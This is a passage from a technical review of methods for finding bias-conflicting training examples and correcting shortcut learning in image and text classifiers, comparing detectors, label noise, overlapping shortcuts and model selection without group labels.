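Some of the failures may have found real biases other than the labelled one. On CelebA Blond, the images often grouped by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, they grouped by a black bar that covered part of a few images and appeared only in the healthy class. With so few images, features like these can correlate with the label by chance, and the classifier may well have used them. The datasets don't label these features, so clusters based on them could not be scored.

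### Attribution maps and embeddings

SpRAy clusters attribution maps, which show what a particular classifier relied on, so it can ignore differences in pose or lighting that don't affect the prediction. Self-supervised embeddings don't depend on the classifier, so trees in the background can make two embeddings similar even if no classifier uses the trees to identify birds. SpRAy can't find a shortcut that the classifier doesn't use, and it has less to find when the classifier uses the shortcut only moderately.

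This may be part of why CelebA Blond was so difficult. The uncorrected classifiers scored about 40% on its worst group, compared with less than 10% on both versions of CelebA Smiling. Gender also shows in many parts of a face, while a watermark is always in the same corner.

SpRAy's failures therefore don't show that clustering self-supervised embeddings would have failed on the same images, and Delzer and Bender did not try it. They write that SpRAy seems to have no broadly applicable alternative except manual labelling, but they overlook methods that cluster embeddings, such as GEORGE.

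### Better flags, worse models

Delzer and Bender trained the same correction methods with SpRAy's labels and with the true ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy for group DRO, which they applied to the already biased classifiers:

| Setting | No correction | SpRAy's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 56.0 | 58.8 |
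| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 40.8 | 4.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 38.6 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

On CelebA Smiling, labels that were wrong for most of the flagged images gave a far better model than the true labels did. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation sets they used to choose the final models. With two images per minority group, one image changes that group's validation accuracy by 50 percentage points. These results are too noisy to show how accurate the flags were.

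### Clusters of CLIP embeddings

*SAGE* generates extra training images for rare clusters. It clusters CLIP embeddings separately within each class, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. To check the clusters directly, the researchers pooled the training and validation images and measured purity, the share of images whose shortcut value is the most common one in their cluster.

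Purity needs a baseline, because even a single cluster containing a whole class can be fairly pure if most of that class has the same background. The last column gives this baseline, calculated from the group counts in *SAGE*:

| Dataset | Images | Clusters | Purity (%) | One cluster per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5,994 | 180 | 93.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 182,637 | 1,089 | 98.2 | 58.0 |
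| MetaShift | 1,105 | 113 | 72.5 | 63.2 |

The CelebA result is a success on natural photographs, because CLIP's embeddings separate men from women almost completely even though the clustering used no gender labels. But the result doesn't show that the clusters isolate the blond men. About 3,300 images show the less common gender in their cluster, and the pooled data contain only 1,569 blond men, so in principle every blond man could be in a cluster made up mostly of blond women.

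The Waterbirds figure gives a stronger guarantee. Only about 380 images have the less common background in their cluster, so at least 459 of the 839 bias-conflicting images (55%) must be in clusters where most images conflict. The true share could be much higher. However, adding the balanced validation images raises the conflicting share from 5% in the training set to 14% in the pooled data, which probably makes the clusters easier to form.

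The researchers offer two possible reasons for the lower purity on MetaShift. Their version has four training backgrounds (beds, sofas, benches and bikes) instead of two. Cats and dogs also vary in ways unrelated to the background, and these differences may compete with it during clustering. The clusters average fewer than ten images, and small clusters tend to be purer by chance.

MetaShift's training set has no bias-conflicting images, so purity can't measure how well a method detects them. All the cats are on beds or sofas, all the dogs are with benches or bikes, and the test images show both animals on shelves. SAGE still raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1%, using its generated images both for training and as a balanced validation set.

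SAGE uses small cluster size as an indirect sign that a cluster is bias-conflicting, and generates more images for small clusters. On Waterbirds, this picked out two clusters of 25 training images each in which the bird didn't match the background, but according to the paper, other small clusters may reflect pose or lighting.

### Hair length instead of gender

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* looks for spurious directions in a trained network's embedding, not individual training examples. It cuts images into patches and breaks down the network's activations into about ten recurring patterns per class, which it calls concepts. It then slightly changes the activations of misclassified images in the direction that would correct the prediction.

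If the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, this correction tends to add the concept "sea", even though the bird was already visible. If it mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction tends to remove "sea". A concept's bias score averages two rates: how often the correction adds the concept to images of the class that the network missed, and how often it removes the concept from images wrongly assigned to the class. Changes in the opposite direction are subtracted from each rate. Concepts that score above 0.55 count as spurious.

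The results match the known shortcuts on the two artificial benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, networks trained on biased data had a concept closely aligned with colour. On Waterbirds, background filled on average more than 80% of the most typical patches for the high-scoring concepts. An image-labelling model described the patches for one landbird concept as bamboo and those for a waterbird concept as waves and sea.

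On CelebA, the match with gender was weak. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for two unrelated yes-or-no variables and 1 or −1 for a perfect match. Among statistically significant pairs, the average absolute value was 0.16 for the flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others. On Waterbirds, the averages were 0.39 and 0.15. The patches for one concept linked to blond hair seemed to show the shape and length of the hair. The researchers suggest that small patches can capture only local signs of gender, such as hair length, eyeshadow or lips.

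Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 45.4%, but with a spread of 17.9 points between runs, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Han and Zou found a similar pattern in the CelebA images for which GIC inferred the wrong gender. Women with short hair made up 91.7% of these errors and men with long hair the other 8.3%. If the network relies on hair length rather than gender, a short-haired blond woman may be a true bias-conflicting example, although flagging her counts as an error when gender is the standard. On Waterbirds, GIC tended to classify water backgrounds with prominent trees as land.

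Scoring a detector against CelebA's gender labels may therefore underestimate how well it finds the images that contradict a network's shortcut. But Han and Zou warn that false flags can fill the supposed minority group with blond women, which makes the imbalance worse for training methods that resample the groups.

Flags can also favour the clearest cases. In BFFHQ, most of the young faces are women and most of the old faces are men. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* shows that its score is highest for obvious exceptions, such as boys and very elderly women, and lower for men at the older end of "young" and elderly women who look younger than they are. A short list of the highest-scoring images would therefore underrepresent borderline exceptions.

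### When perfect flags are not enough

*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCoAnimals, a harder test than Waterbirds. It consists of natural photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The shortcut is the background, which is land or water for the birds and indoor or outdoor for the dogs.

*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8.3% for ERM on this dataset, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. With true group labels, group DRO reached 36.7%, and training on equal numbers from each group reached 41.1%. By comparison, group DRO scores about 90% on Waterbirds. A detector with perfect precision and recall would supply the same group information, so models trained with these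 methods would still misclassify most of the worst group.

Detectors are also unlikely to be perfect on such data. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), a later version of the paper by Joshi and colleagues, adds the SpuCoSun dataset and compares eight methods on five datasets. It concludes that existing methods for inferring groups struggle when networks learn the spurious feature more slowly than in the usual benchmarks.

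Other training methods may improve worst-group accuracy more with the same labels. In Delzer and Bender's study, group DRO with true labels raised it from 40.6% to only 43.0% on asymmetric CelebA Blond. RR-ClArC, which used the same labels to find the shortcut's direction in the embedding and penalised the network for relying on it, reached 66.1%. A third method, CFKD, reached 67.9% without group labels. It alters copies of the training images to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then decides whether the true class has changed too. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network trained on balanced data.

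*Spawrious* poses a different difficulty in its one-to-one version, where the test images show each dog breed on backgrounds it never had in training. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate the dataset's 152,064 pictures of four breeds against six backgrounds, such as jungle, beach and snow. In training, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single background.

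The images on the shared background are bias-neutral because that background is equally common for every breed. The training set contains no bias-conflicting images for a detector to find.

The many-to-many version has no conflicting images either. It links two breeds to one pair of backgrounds and the other two to another pair, and the pairs swap at test time. On the hardest split, a ResNet-18 trained with ERM reached 47.0% accuracy. Group DRO, which used the records of the two training environments, reached 52.8%, and the best of the six methods tested reached 58.3%.

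Methods that don't depend on finding bias-conflicting examples can still be tried on training data that has none. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) presents one that uses no group labels in training and tests it on Spawrious, MetaShift and a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matches the bird.

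## What explains the failures?

A detector can't find bias-conflicting examples in training data that has none, but detectors also miss many that are there and flag many ordinary images by mistake. These errors have at least five possible causes, several of which can apply at once: the shortcut is too weak to stand out, something else stands out more, some labels are wrong, several shortcuts overlap, or the encoder doesn't separate the relevant features.

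### A weak shortcut

A classifier can learn a shortcut that appears in few images or covers few pixels. Such a shortcut may add little to the distance between two embeddings. If images with it are no easier to learn than the others, a classifier's errors don't reveal it either.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, created this situation with faces from CelebA, using gender as the label and eyeglasses as the shortcut. In one version, the training set had 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without. The network became much less accurate on women with glasses, even when only 10% of the men wore them.

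They then trained the network with strong weight decay and looked at its errors after one or two epochs, which is a common way to expose a shortcut. This separates images with the shortcut from those without it on the usual CelebA hair colour task, but it did not on the glasses task, even when half of the men wore glasses.

Strictly speaking, this training set has no conflicting images to flag. Everyone with glasses is a man, and the absence of glasses is only weak evidence of gender (a magnitude of 0.06 nats), since a third of the people without them are also men. The experiment shows that early errors don't identify which images contain the shortcut, but it doesn't measure a detector's recall.

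A second experiment varied the strength of the shortcut. The researchers drew a vertical line through some training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At test time, they drew the line on images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. With a strong line, the network assigned 58.0% of them to the first class, and almost all the training images with the line were in the easier half of the data. With a weaker line, it assigned 13.76%, and the training images with the line were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Ranking by difficulty therefore doesn't help find the images with the weaker line, even though that line still causes errors at test time.

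Training images whose core feature was hard to learn caused most of the errors. When the researchers drew the line on the 100 easiest images of the class, the network misclassified almost none of the test images. When they drew it on the 100 hardest, the network misclassified nearly all of them, even though those 100 images made up only 0.2% of the training set. The result was similar for text when they added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictory sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy was 55.22% with the easiest pairs and 1.04% with the hardest, compared with 67.42% when no training example contained a negation word.

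Their remedy, which needs no flags, removes the hardest images from each class. On the glasses task, removing a small share was enough to raise accuracy on women with glasses. But error-based methods give extra weight to hard images, and on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong, the hardest images are mostly the conflicting ones. Someone who doesn't know how strong a shortcut is can't tell whether to give the hard images extra weight or remove them.

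Mulchandani and Kim studied difficulty scores and errors, not embeddings, so their explanation is well tested for error-based flags but only a proposal for embedding-based ones. A pretrained encoder might separate faces with glasses easily. The same limit applies to the explanation that some shortcuts are too complex to stand out. Qiu and colleagues found poor flags when a network learned both features at the same time, but they too tested methods that follow a classifier's training. A version of the line experiment could test whether weak shortcuts also explain the failures of embedding-based methods, by checking whether the flags improve when the shortcut is made larger or more frequent and everything else stays the same.

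### A stronger feature that isn't the shortcut

Distances between embeddings mostly reflect whatever varies most across the images. If the bird varies most, the prototype rule flags waterbirds that look like landbirds, whatever their background. If pose, lighting or an artefact such as the black bars in Camelyon17 varies most, the clusters will group images by that feature instead. The flagged images are then unusual, but they don't conflict with the shortcut.

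*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. The paper ranks training examples by their distance from their class prototype in a pretrained embedding, and measures how well the ranking identifies conflicting examples. The table gives average precision in percent. In this version of UrbanCars, the shortcut is the object near the car.

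| Dataset | Random order | Distance to prototype | Distance after fine-tuning the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift | 30.4 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| CivilComments | 38.2 | 37.3 | 45.8 |

The distance to the nearest k-means centre was also close to random on these datasets. Both distances worked on Colored MNIST and, less well, on Waterbirds. Two scores from a trained classifier (EL2N and the entropy of its predictions) were clearly better than random on all five datasets. The classifiers had evidently learned shortcuts that the distances did not detect.

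This doesn't prove that the embeddings encoded the shortcuts only weakly. Dharmasiri and colleagues did not try the prototype rule, which might have worked on the same embeddings because it is less sensitive to irrelevant variation than the distance to a single prototype.

A more direct test is to remove the strongest competing feature and flag examples again. If the flags improve, the shortcut was present but outweighed. Zhu and colleagues found that removing class information from CLIP's embeddings helped much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. This suggests that class outweighed the shortcut on CelebA, while the small gain on Waterbirds suggests that it did not outweigh the background there.

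*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* includes a similar test for irrelevant variation. Its method, CHORD, can rescale an embedding so that directions that vary a lot within classes count for less. On MultiNLI, adding flags from the rescaled embedding raised worst-group accuracy from 73.12% to 73.36%, or from 74.19% to 75.25% when the method also used other encoders. If irrelevant variation had been the main obstacle on this dataset, the gain would probably have been larger.

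CHORD also tries to recognise splits that have nothing to do with the shortcut. It works as follows:

1. Apply the prototype rule in several embeddings, which gives several ways of splitting each class into flagged and unflagged images.
2. For each split, learn a rescaling of the classifier's own embedding that shrinks the difference between the two parts.
3. Keep a flagged image only if the classifier's own embedding also flagged it and the rescaling brings it back to its labelled class.

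Step 3 checks that images return to their class. Shrinking the effect of the background should bring a waterbird on land back to the other waterbirds, while shrinking the effect of pose should not. On CelebA, the researchers replaced a split based on CLIP with a random one. With the random split, worst-group accuracy was 77.10% without the check and 83.42% with it. The CLIP split gave 85.90% either way. The check limits the damage from a meaningless split, but a random split that goes through it still gives a fairly good model, so passing the check is weak evidence that a split follows the shortcut.

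### Label errors

Mislabelled images, such as a landbird on land recorded as a waterbird, also cause false flags. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 500 are bias-conflicting and 300 are mislabelled. A detector that flags every disagreement between shortcut and label flags 800 images, and its precision is

500 / (500 + 300) = 62.5%

This ignores images that are both mislabelled and conflicting. With two classes and errors that fall at random, there would be about 15 of them, and the detector would miss them because their wrong labels match their backgrounds. It would flag 485 correctly labelled conflicting images and 285 mislabelled ones, for a precision of 63.0%. The number of conflicting images affects precision far more than the overlap does. With 50 conflicting images instead of 500 and the same 300 errors, precision would be about 14%.

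Researchers have tested this explanation by deliberately adding wrong labels. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found that *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* did worse than ordinary training when a small share of the labels was wrong. Both methods gave similar scores to mislabelled aligned images and correctly labelled conflicting ones. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), *Learning from Failure* collapsed during training when 1% of a coloured-digit dataset had random labels, but the other debiasing methods tolerated the noise.

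Cleaning the labels first can make things worse. Ahn and Yun took a biased dataset with almost 5,000 wrong labels and tried several methods for removing them. Nearly all the methods removed most of the wrong labels, but they also removed valuable bias-conflicting images, which are hard to learn for a different reason.

Ahn and Yun instead use a score that ignores the recorded label. They train a biased network on the examples it finds easy and compute the entropy of its prediction for each image:

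H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the probability of each class. A camel in the desert gets a confident prediction even if someone labelled it "horse", so its entropy is low. A camel in a forest gets an uncertain prediction and a high entropy. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images and 10% wrong labels, training with this score and then handling the wrong labels raised accuracy on balanced test data from 39.24% to 91.81%. The score does require the biased network to be unsure about conflicting images. A network that had learned only the background could be confidently wrong about the camel in the forest, and the score would then miss it.

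A small set of clean examples with group labels also helps to tell the two kinds apart. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare each training image with validation images from the conflicting groups, but only within its recorded class. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird is compared with real waterbirds on land. It has the right background but the wrong bird, so its embedding is far from theirs and it gets little weight. Their method, POTER, computes the weights as

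weight ∝ exp(−f / τ)

where f measures how much harder it becomes to match the training data to the reference images if this image counts for more, and τ sets how strongly the weights differ.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, for different shares of wrong labels. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss images, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels using each image's nearest neighbours.

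| Method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Group DRO has group labels for the whole training set and needs no detector, so wrong labels must also do harm after detection.

Neighbour-based correction does worse when label errors are concentrated in the conflicting groups. If most waterbirds on land have the wrong label, for example, a vote among neighbours spreads the error. As the share of wrong labels in these groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3%.

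*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean set with group labels. In tests with up to 40% of the other labels deliberately corrupted, its method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero and most of the correctly labelled ones higher weights than majority examples.

Of the five explanations, this one is the easiest to check on a new dataset. Someone who knows the classes can count the wrong labels in a random sample of flagged images, without knowing what the shortcut is. Corrupted images are also worth checking for, because a classifier may get them wrong whichever group they belong to (*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, 2024).

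### Overlapping shortcuts

An image can conflict with one shortcut and agree with another. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 car images has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. Each matches the label in 95% of images, independently of the other. Then 9,025 images agree with both shortcuts, 475 conflict only with the background, 475 conflict only with the object, and 25 conflict with both.

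The two-coordinate model of the prototype rule shows what happens to them. Give the embedding a second spurious coordinate, so that B₁ is the strength of the background and B₂ that of the object, and let r be the share of images that match each shortcut. For an image that conflicts only with the background, the object pulls it back towards its own class. The rule flags it only if

(B₁² − B₂²)(2r − 1) > 1

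If the two shortcuts are equally strong, the left side is zero and the rule never flags an image that conflicts with only one of them, however strong they are. If (B₁² + B₂²)(2r − 1) exceeds 1, the rule would flag the images that conflict with both, which are 25 of the 975 images (2.6%) that conflict with at least one. If one shortcut is much stronger, the rule flags images that conflict with the stronger one and misses those that conflict only with the weaker one.

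Trained models show the same kind of compensation. *BAdd* lists results for UrbanCars, in percentage points of accuracy lost compared with test data that have the same proportions as the training data:

| Method | Only the background conflicts | Only the object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Failure* | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
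| Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| BAdd | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

*Learning from Failure* loses more than twice as much accuracy when both shortcuts conflict with the label as the two separate losses would suggest. When only the background conflicts, the final model usually still classifies the car correctly. If the biased network that supplies the flags does too, most of these cars will look easy, but the table doesn't show which examples were flagged. More directly, Kappiyath and colleagues found that the order in which an ordinary network learned UrbanCars images had little to do with which shortcuts they contained.

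BAdd does much better, but it needs labels for the shortcuts. During training, it adds features that encode them to the input of the last layer, so the rest of the network gains little from learning them again. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi argue in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* that methods without such labels usually assume at most one dominant shortcut. Their own method trains a separate encoder for each known shortcut, then penalises the main network for relying on the features those encoders learned. On digits with both a coloured background and a coloured foreground, each matching the digit 99% of the time, it reached 74.6% accuracy, against 69.5% for BAdd and 25.5% for ordinary training. This shows that overlapping shortcuts are manageable once someone has identified them, but not that any method can find them.

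Shortcuts also overlap in data that wasn't constructed for an experiment. In CelebA, 80.6% of the women wear lipstick and 66.3% wear heavy makeup, while almost no men do either. Yet tests of detectors often don't include overlapping shortcuts. Delzer and Bender, for example, consider one shortcut at a time.

CHORD tested one speech-emotion model under five groupings based on the speakers' sex, race and age. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 59.63% to 67.02%, with gains under every grouping. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the method recovered each shortcut separately.

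With records of both shortcuts, we can test whether overlap causes the failures. If it does, recall should be much higher for images that conflict with both shortcuts than for images that conflict with only one.

### What the encoder separates

An encoder learns to separate features that were useful in its own training, and the shortcut in a new dataset may not be one of them. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) looks for information about the background in representations of Waterbirds images from three encoders: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the larger RegNetY, and the self-supervised DINOv2.

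Researchers outlined the bird in each training image and measured how strongly each component of the embedding depended on pixels inside and outside the outline. Then they trained linear classifiers on only the most bird-related components. This raised worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 and RegNetY, but not for DINOv2, whose components seem to mix information about the bird and the background.

Mixed components don't necessarily make distance-based flags worse. Rotating an embedding mixes all its components but leaves every distance unchanged, so the prototype rule and k-means would flag the same images before and after. Mixing matters more for methods that rescale one component at a time, such as NSF and the check in CHORD, because shrinking a mixed component also removes some of the information about the bird.

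Darbinyan and colleagues also trained a linear autoencoder, which splits the embedding into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. The autoencoder needs true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50, in percent:

| Input to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 60.2 |
| Its 20 main directions of variation | 51.3 |
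| The 100 most bird-related components | 67.7 |
| The autoencoder's bird part | 78.7 |
| The 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7 |
| Full embedding, with training data balanced by background | 82.9 |

A classifier trained on balanced data reached 82.9%, so the embedding contained enough information about the bird. But its main directions of variation also carried information about the background, and keeping only those directions made the classifier worse. Keeping only those directions probably helps with flagging bias-conflicting examples, however.

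CHORD tests the effect of adding other encoders to the classifier's own embedding. On CelebA, the classifier's embedding alone gave 84.27% worst-group accuracy. Adding any one of six pretrained encoders raised this by 2.1 points (Barlow Twins) to 3.5 points (SimCLR), with CLIP, BLIP, DINO and SwAV in between. All six together reached 89.06%, while random splits of the same sizes gave only 75.28%, so the encoders did contribute information. However, CHORD discards any image that the classifier's own embedding did not flag, so the other encoders can improve the choice among flagged images but can't recover a conflicting image that the classifier's embedding missed.

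These comparisons show that the choice of encoder matters, but they don't establish that the pretraining data are the reason, because the encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method. Isolating the effect of the data would require training the same network in the same way on different collections of images and comparing which examples are flagged.

### An order for diagnosis

Someone with true group labels for a sample of images can first check that the training set contains bias-conflicting examples, then ask three questions to narrow down the cause of the failure.

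The first check is whether a linear probe can predict the shortcut from the embedding. The probe's training set should contain equal numbers of images from each group, because on the original Waterbirds training set, a probe that used only bird features could predict the background correctly 95% of the time. If a probe trained on balanced groups does little better than chance, the encoder is probably the problem, and it makes sense to try another encoder or an earlier layer.

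If the probe succeeds, the next question is whether the shortcut dominates the distances. A probe can succeed even when it doesn't. Suppose B is 0.3 and the embeddings vary around their group means with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe would then identify the background in 99.9% of images, but the prototype rule needs B to exceed 1.05 when 95% of each class is aligned. B can be estimated from the group means:

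B² = squared distance between backgrounds within a class / squared distance between classes on the same background

Waterbirds seems to pass this test in some encoders. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of images that share a background and have very similar embeddings, both in CLIP and in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, even though the birds are quite different. These are selected examples, so they don't replace the measurement. If B is too small, removing the class direction or the largest variation within classes should show whether the shortcut is weak or just outweighed. If there are several known shortcuts, each needs its own B.

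If the shortcut does dominate, the threshold may still be wrong. This can be tested by ranking the images by the difference between their distances to the two prototypes and computing the average precision. If average precision is high but the flags are poor, the threshold is in the wrong place, which can happen when one class is much more skewed than the other. If average precision is also low, the next things to check are label errors and then a second shortcut, because labels can be checked without knowing what the second shortcut is.

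## How can flags be checked and used when no group labels exist?

The diagnostic checks above need group labels for at least a sample of images. Many methods described as label-free also need group labels, because they use worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set to choose settings such as when to stop training the first network.

### What the validation labels are worth

*Just Train Twice* lists this dependence on group labels as a limitation. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) notes that the flagging step in such methods needs careful tuning on those labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still picks the final version of every model it compares by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, even for models trained without them.

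Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, compare results with and without group labels in the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
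| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |

Without the labels, all three debiasing methods do worse than ERM on CelebA. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, report even larger drops on CelebA, to 40.6% for *Just Train Twice* and 24.4% for *Learning from Failure*. But they list the same average accuracy for each method with and without the labels, which two different models would be unlikely to produce, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. (MaskTune's own 86.4% on Waterbirds, which other papers list beside results on the original dataset, comes from a corrected version on which ERM alone reaches 80.8%.)

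Group labels on validation data can help even without a debiasing method. Tsirigotis and colleagues list an ERM network chosen with these labels at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, close to *Just Train Twice* with the same labels. In the runs by Pezeshki and colleagues, the labels barely helped ERM. The results probably differ because the candidate networks were more varied in one study than in the other, and selection can only help if at least one candidate is good.

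In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that a much simpler criterion, accuracy on the worst class, works surprisingly well for choosing models. It requires only the ordinary class labels. It rules out models that neglect a rare class, but it is not very sensitive to reliance on shortcuts. For example, the CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, so raising accuracy on the blond men from 40% to 80% raises accuracy on the blond class by only 2.4 points.

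True group labels don't guarantee a good choice either. With 182 blond men and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 6 points. Some studies had only two validation images per minority group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) finds that overall loss is often a more reliable criterion than worst-group loss when validation data are scarce. With many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) gets better worst-group test accuracy by selecting on the average of the three worst groups.

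### Groups made from a biased classifier's predictions

uLA, which trains a linear probe on self-supervised embeddings and treats its predictions as a record of the shortcut, uses the same predictions for validation. It sorts the validation images by true label y and probe prediction b, then averages the accuracy over all combinations:

balanced accuracy = (1/K²) · Σ A(y, b)

Here K is the number of classes and A(y, b) is the model's accuracy on images with label y and prediction b. For datasets with few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues prefer the lowest A(y, b) to the average.

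Suppose the probe disagrees with the label on 50 of 1,000 validation images, 25 in each of two classes. One model is right on 98% of the other images and 20% of these 50. A second model is right on 93% and 80%. The first model has higher ordinary accuracy (94.1% versus 92.4%), but the second has higher balanced accuracy (86.5% versus 59%).

Across models trained with many different settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, the criterion had a correlation of 0.82 with group-balanced test accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.69 when the probe network was trained on the labels from start to finish. Such a network can fit the whole training set, including the exceptions, and the criterion then becomes ordinary accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77), and the test used only one synthetic dataset.

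XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, chooses its settings by counting. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When a network confidently misclassifies an image from the other half, XRM may replace that image's label with the prediction, with probability

(p − 1/K) · K / (K − 1)

where p is the network's confidence. With two classes, a wrong prediction at 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. The changed labels push both networks further towards the shortcut. XRM keeps the settings that end with the most changed labels and flags every image that either network gets wrong. Group DRO with these flags reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human group labels.

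### Selection by loss and inferred environments

EVaLS, the method in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, starts from a trained ERM network and a held-out set:

1. Split the held-out set into two halves.
2. In the first half, take the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss from each class, for a rough balance of conflicting and aligned images.
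3. Retrain only the network's last layer on these images.
4. Use EIIL to divide each class in the second half into two environments.
5. Repeat with different values of k and other settings, and keep the model with the best accuracy in its worst environment.

The paper compares this with a version that uses true group labels in step 5. Worst-group accuracy is in percent:

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
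|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred environments | 88.4 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| True group labels | 89.4 | 84.6 | 83.5 |

Using inferred environments lowers performance only slightly here. EVaLS retrains on the validation set, and half of the Waterbirds validation images are bias-conflicting, which helps its Waterbirds result somewhat. The CelebA result is stronger evidence because the CelebA validation set is about as skewed as the training set.

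EVaLS doesn't work on CivilComments or MultiNLI. On the datasets with strong shortcuts, the share of minority examples in a class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments. The difference was only 0.8 points in the smaller class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two of the three MultiNLI classes. When the two environments have nearly the same mixture, comparing models on them can't show which model does better on the minority.

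When data contain more than one shortcut, true labels for only one of them can be less useful than inferred environments. In the EVaLS paper's test with two shortcuts, the validation labels covered only one. The fully label-free version of EVaLS did better than the version selected with these labels, and its advantage over DFR grew as the unlabeled shortcut became stronger.

### Generated validation sets

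*SAGE* builds a balanced set instead of looking for one. After clustering the training images within each class, it merges near-duplicate clusters and generates the same number of new images for each remaining cluster. The paper calls the result a validation set but uses it to retrain the last layer. This experiment compares generated sets of three sizes with a real set balanced by true group labels, all on the same ERM network:

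| Images for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Real, group-balanced | 89.7 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| Generated, smallest set | 84.1 | 80.2 | 62.6 |
| Generated, middle set | 88.6 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| Generated, largest set | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |

The CelebA comparison favours the generated images. DFR normally reaches 88.3% on CelebA with real images, but this experiment drew a single random subset and left out DFR's usual regularisation and repeated sampling. The MetaShift result is more impressive because the real images show cats and dogs on shelves, as the test images do, whereas the training images used to produce the generated set show no shelves. However, the best generated set was about twice as large as the real one.

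Results also depend on the size of the set. The middle size worked best on two datasets and the largest on the third, and on MetaShift the smallest set did worse than no retraining. Choosing the size therefore requires group labels or another substitute for them.

### When the same proxy flags and validates

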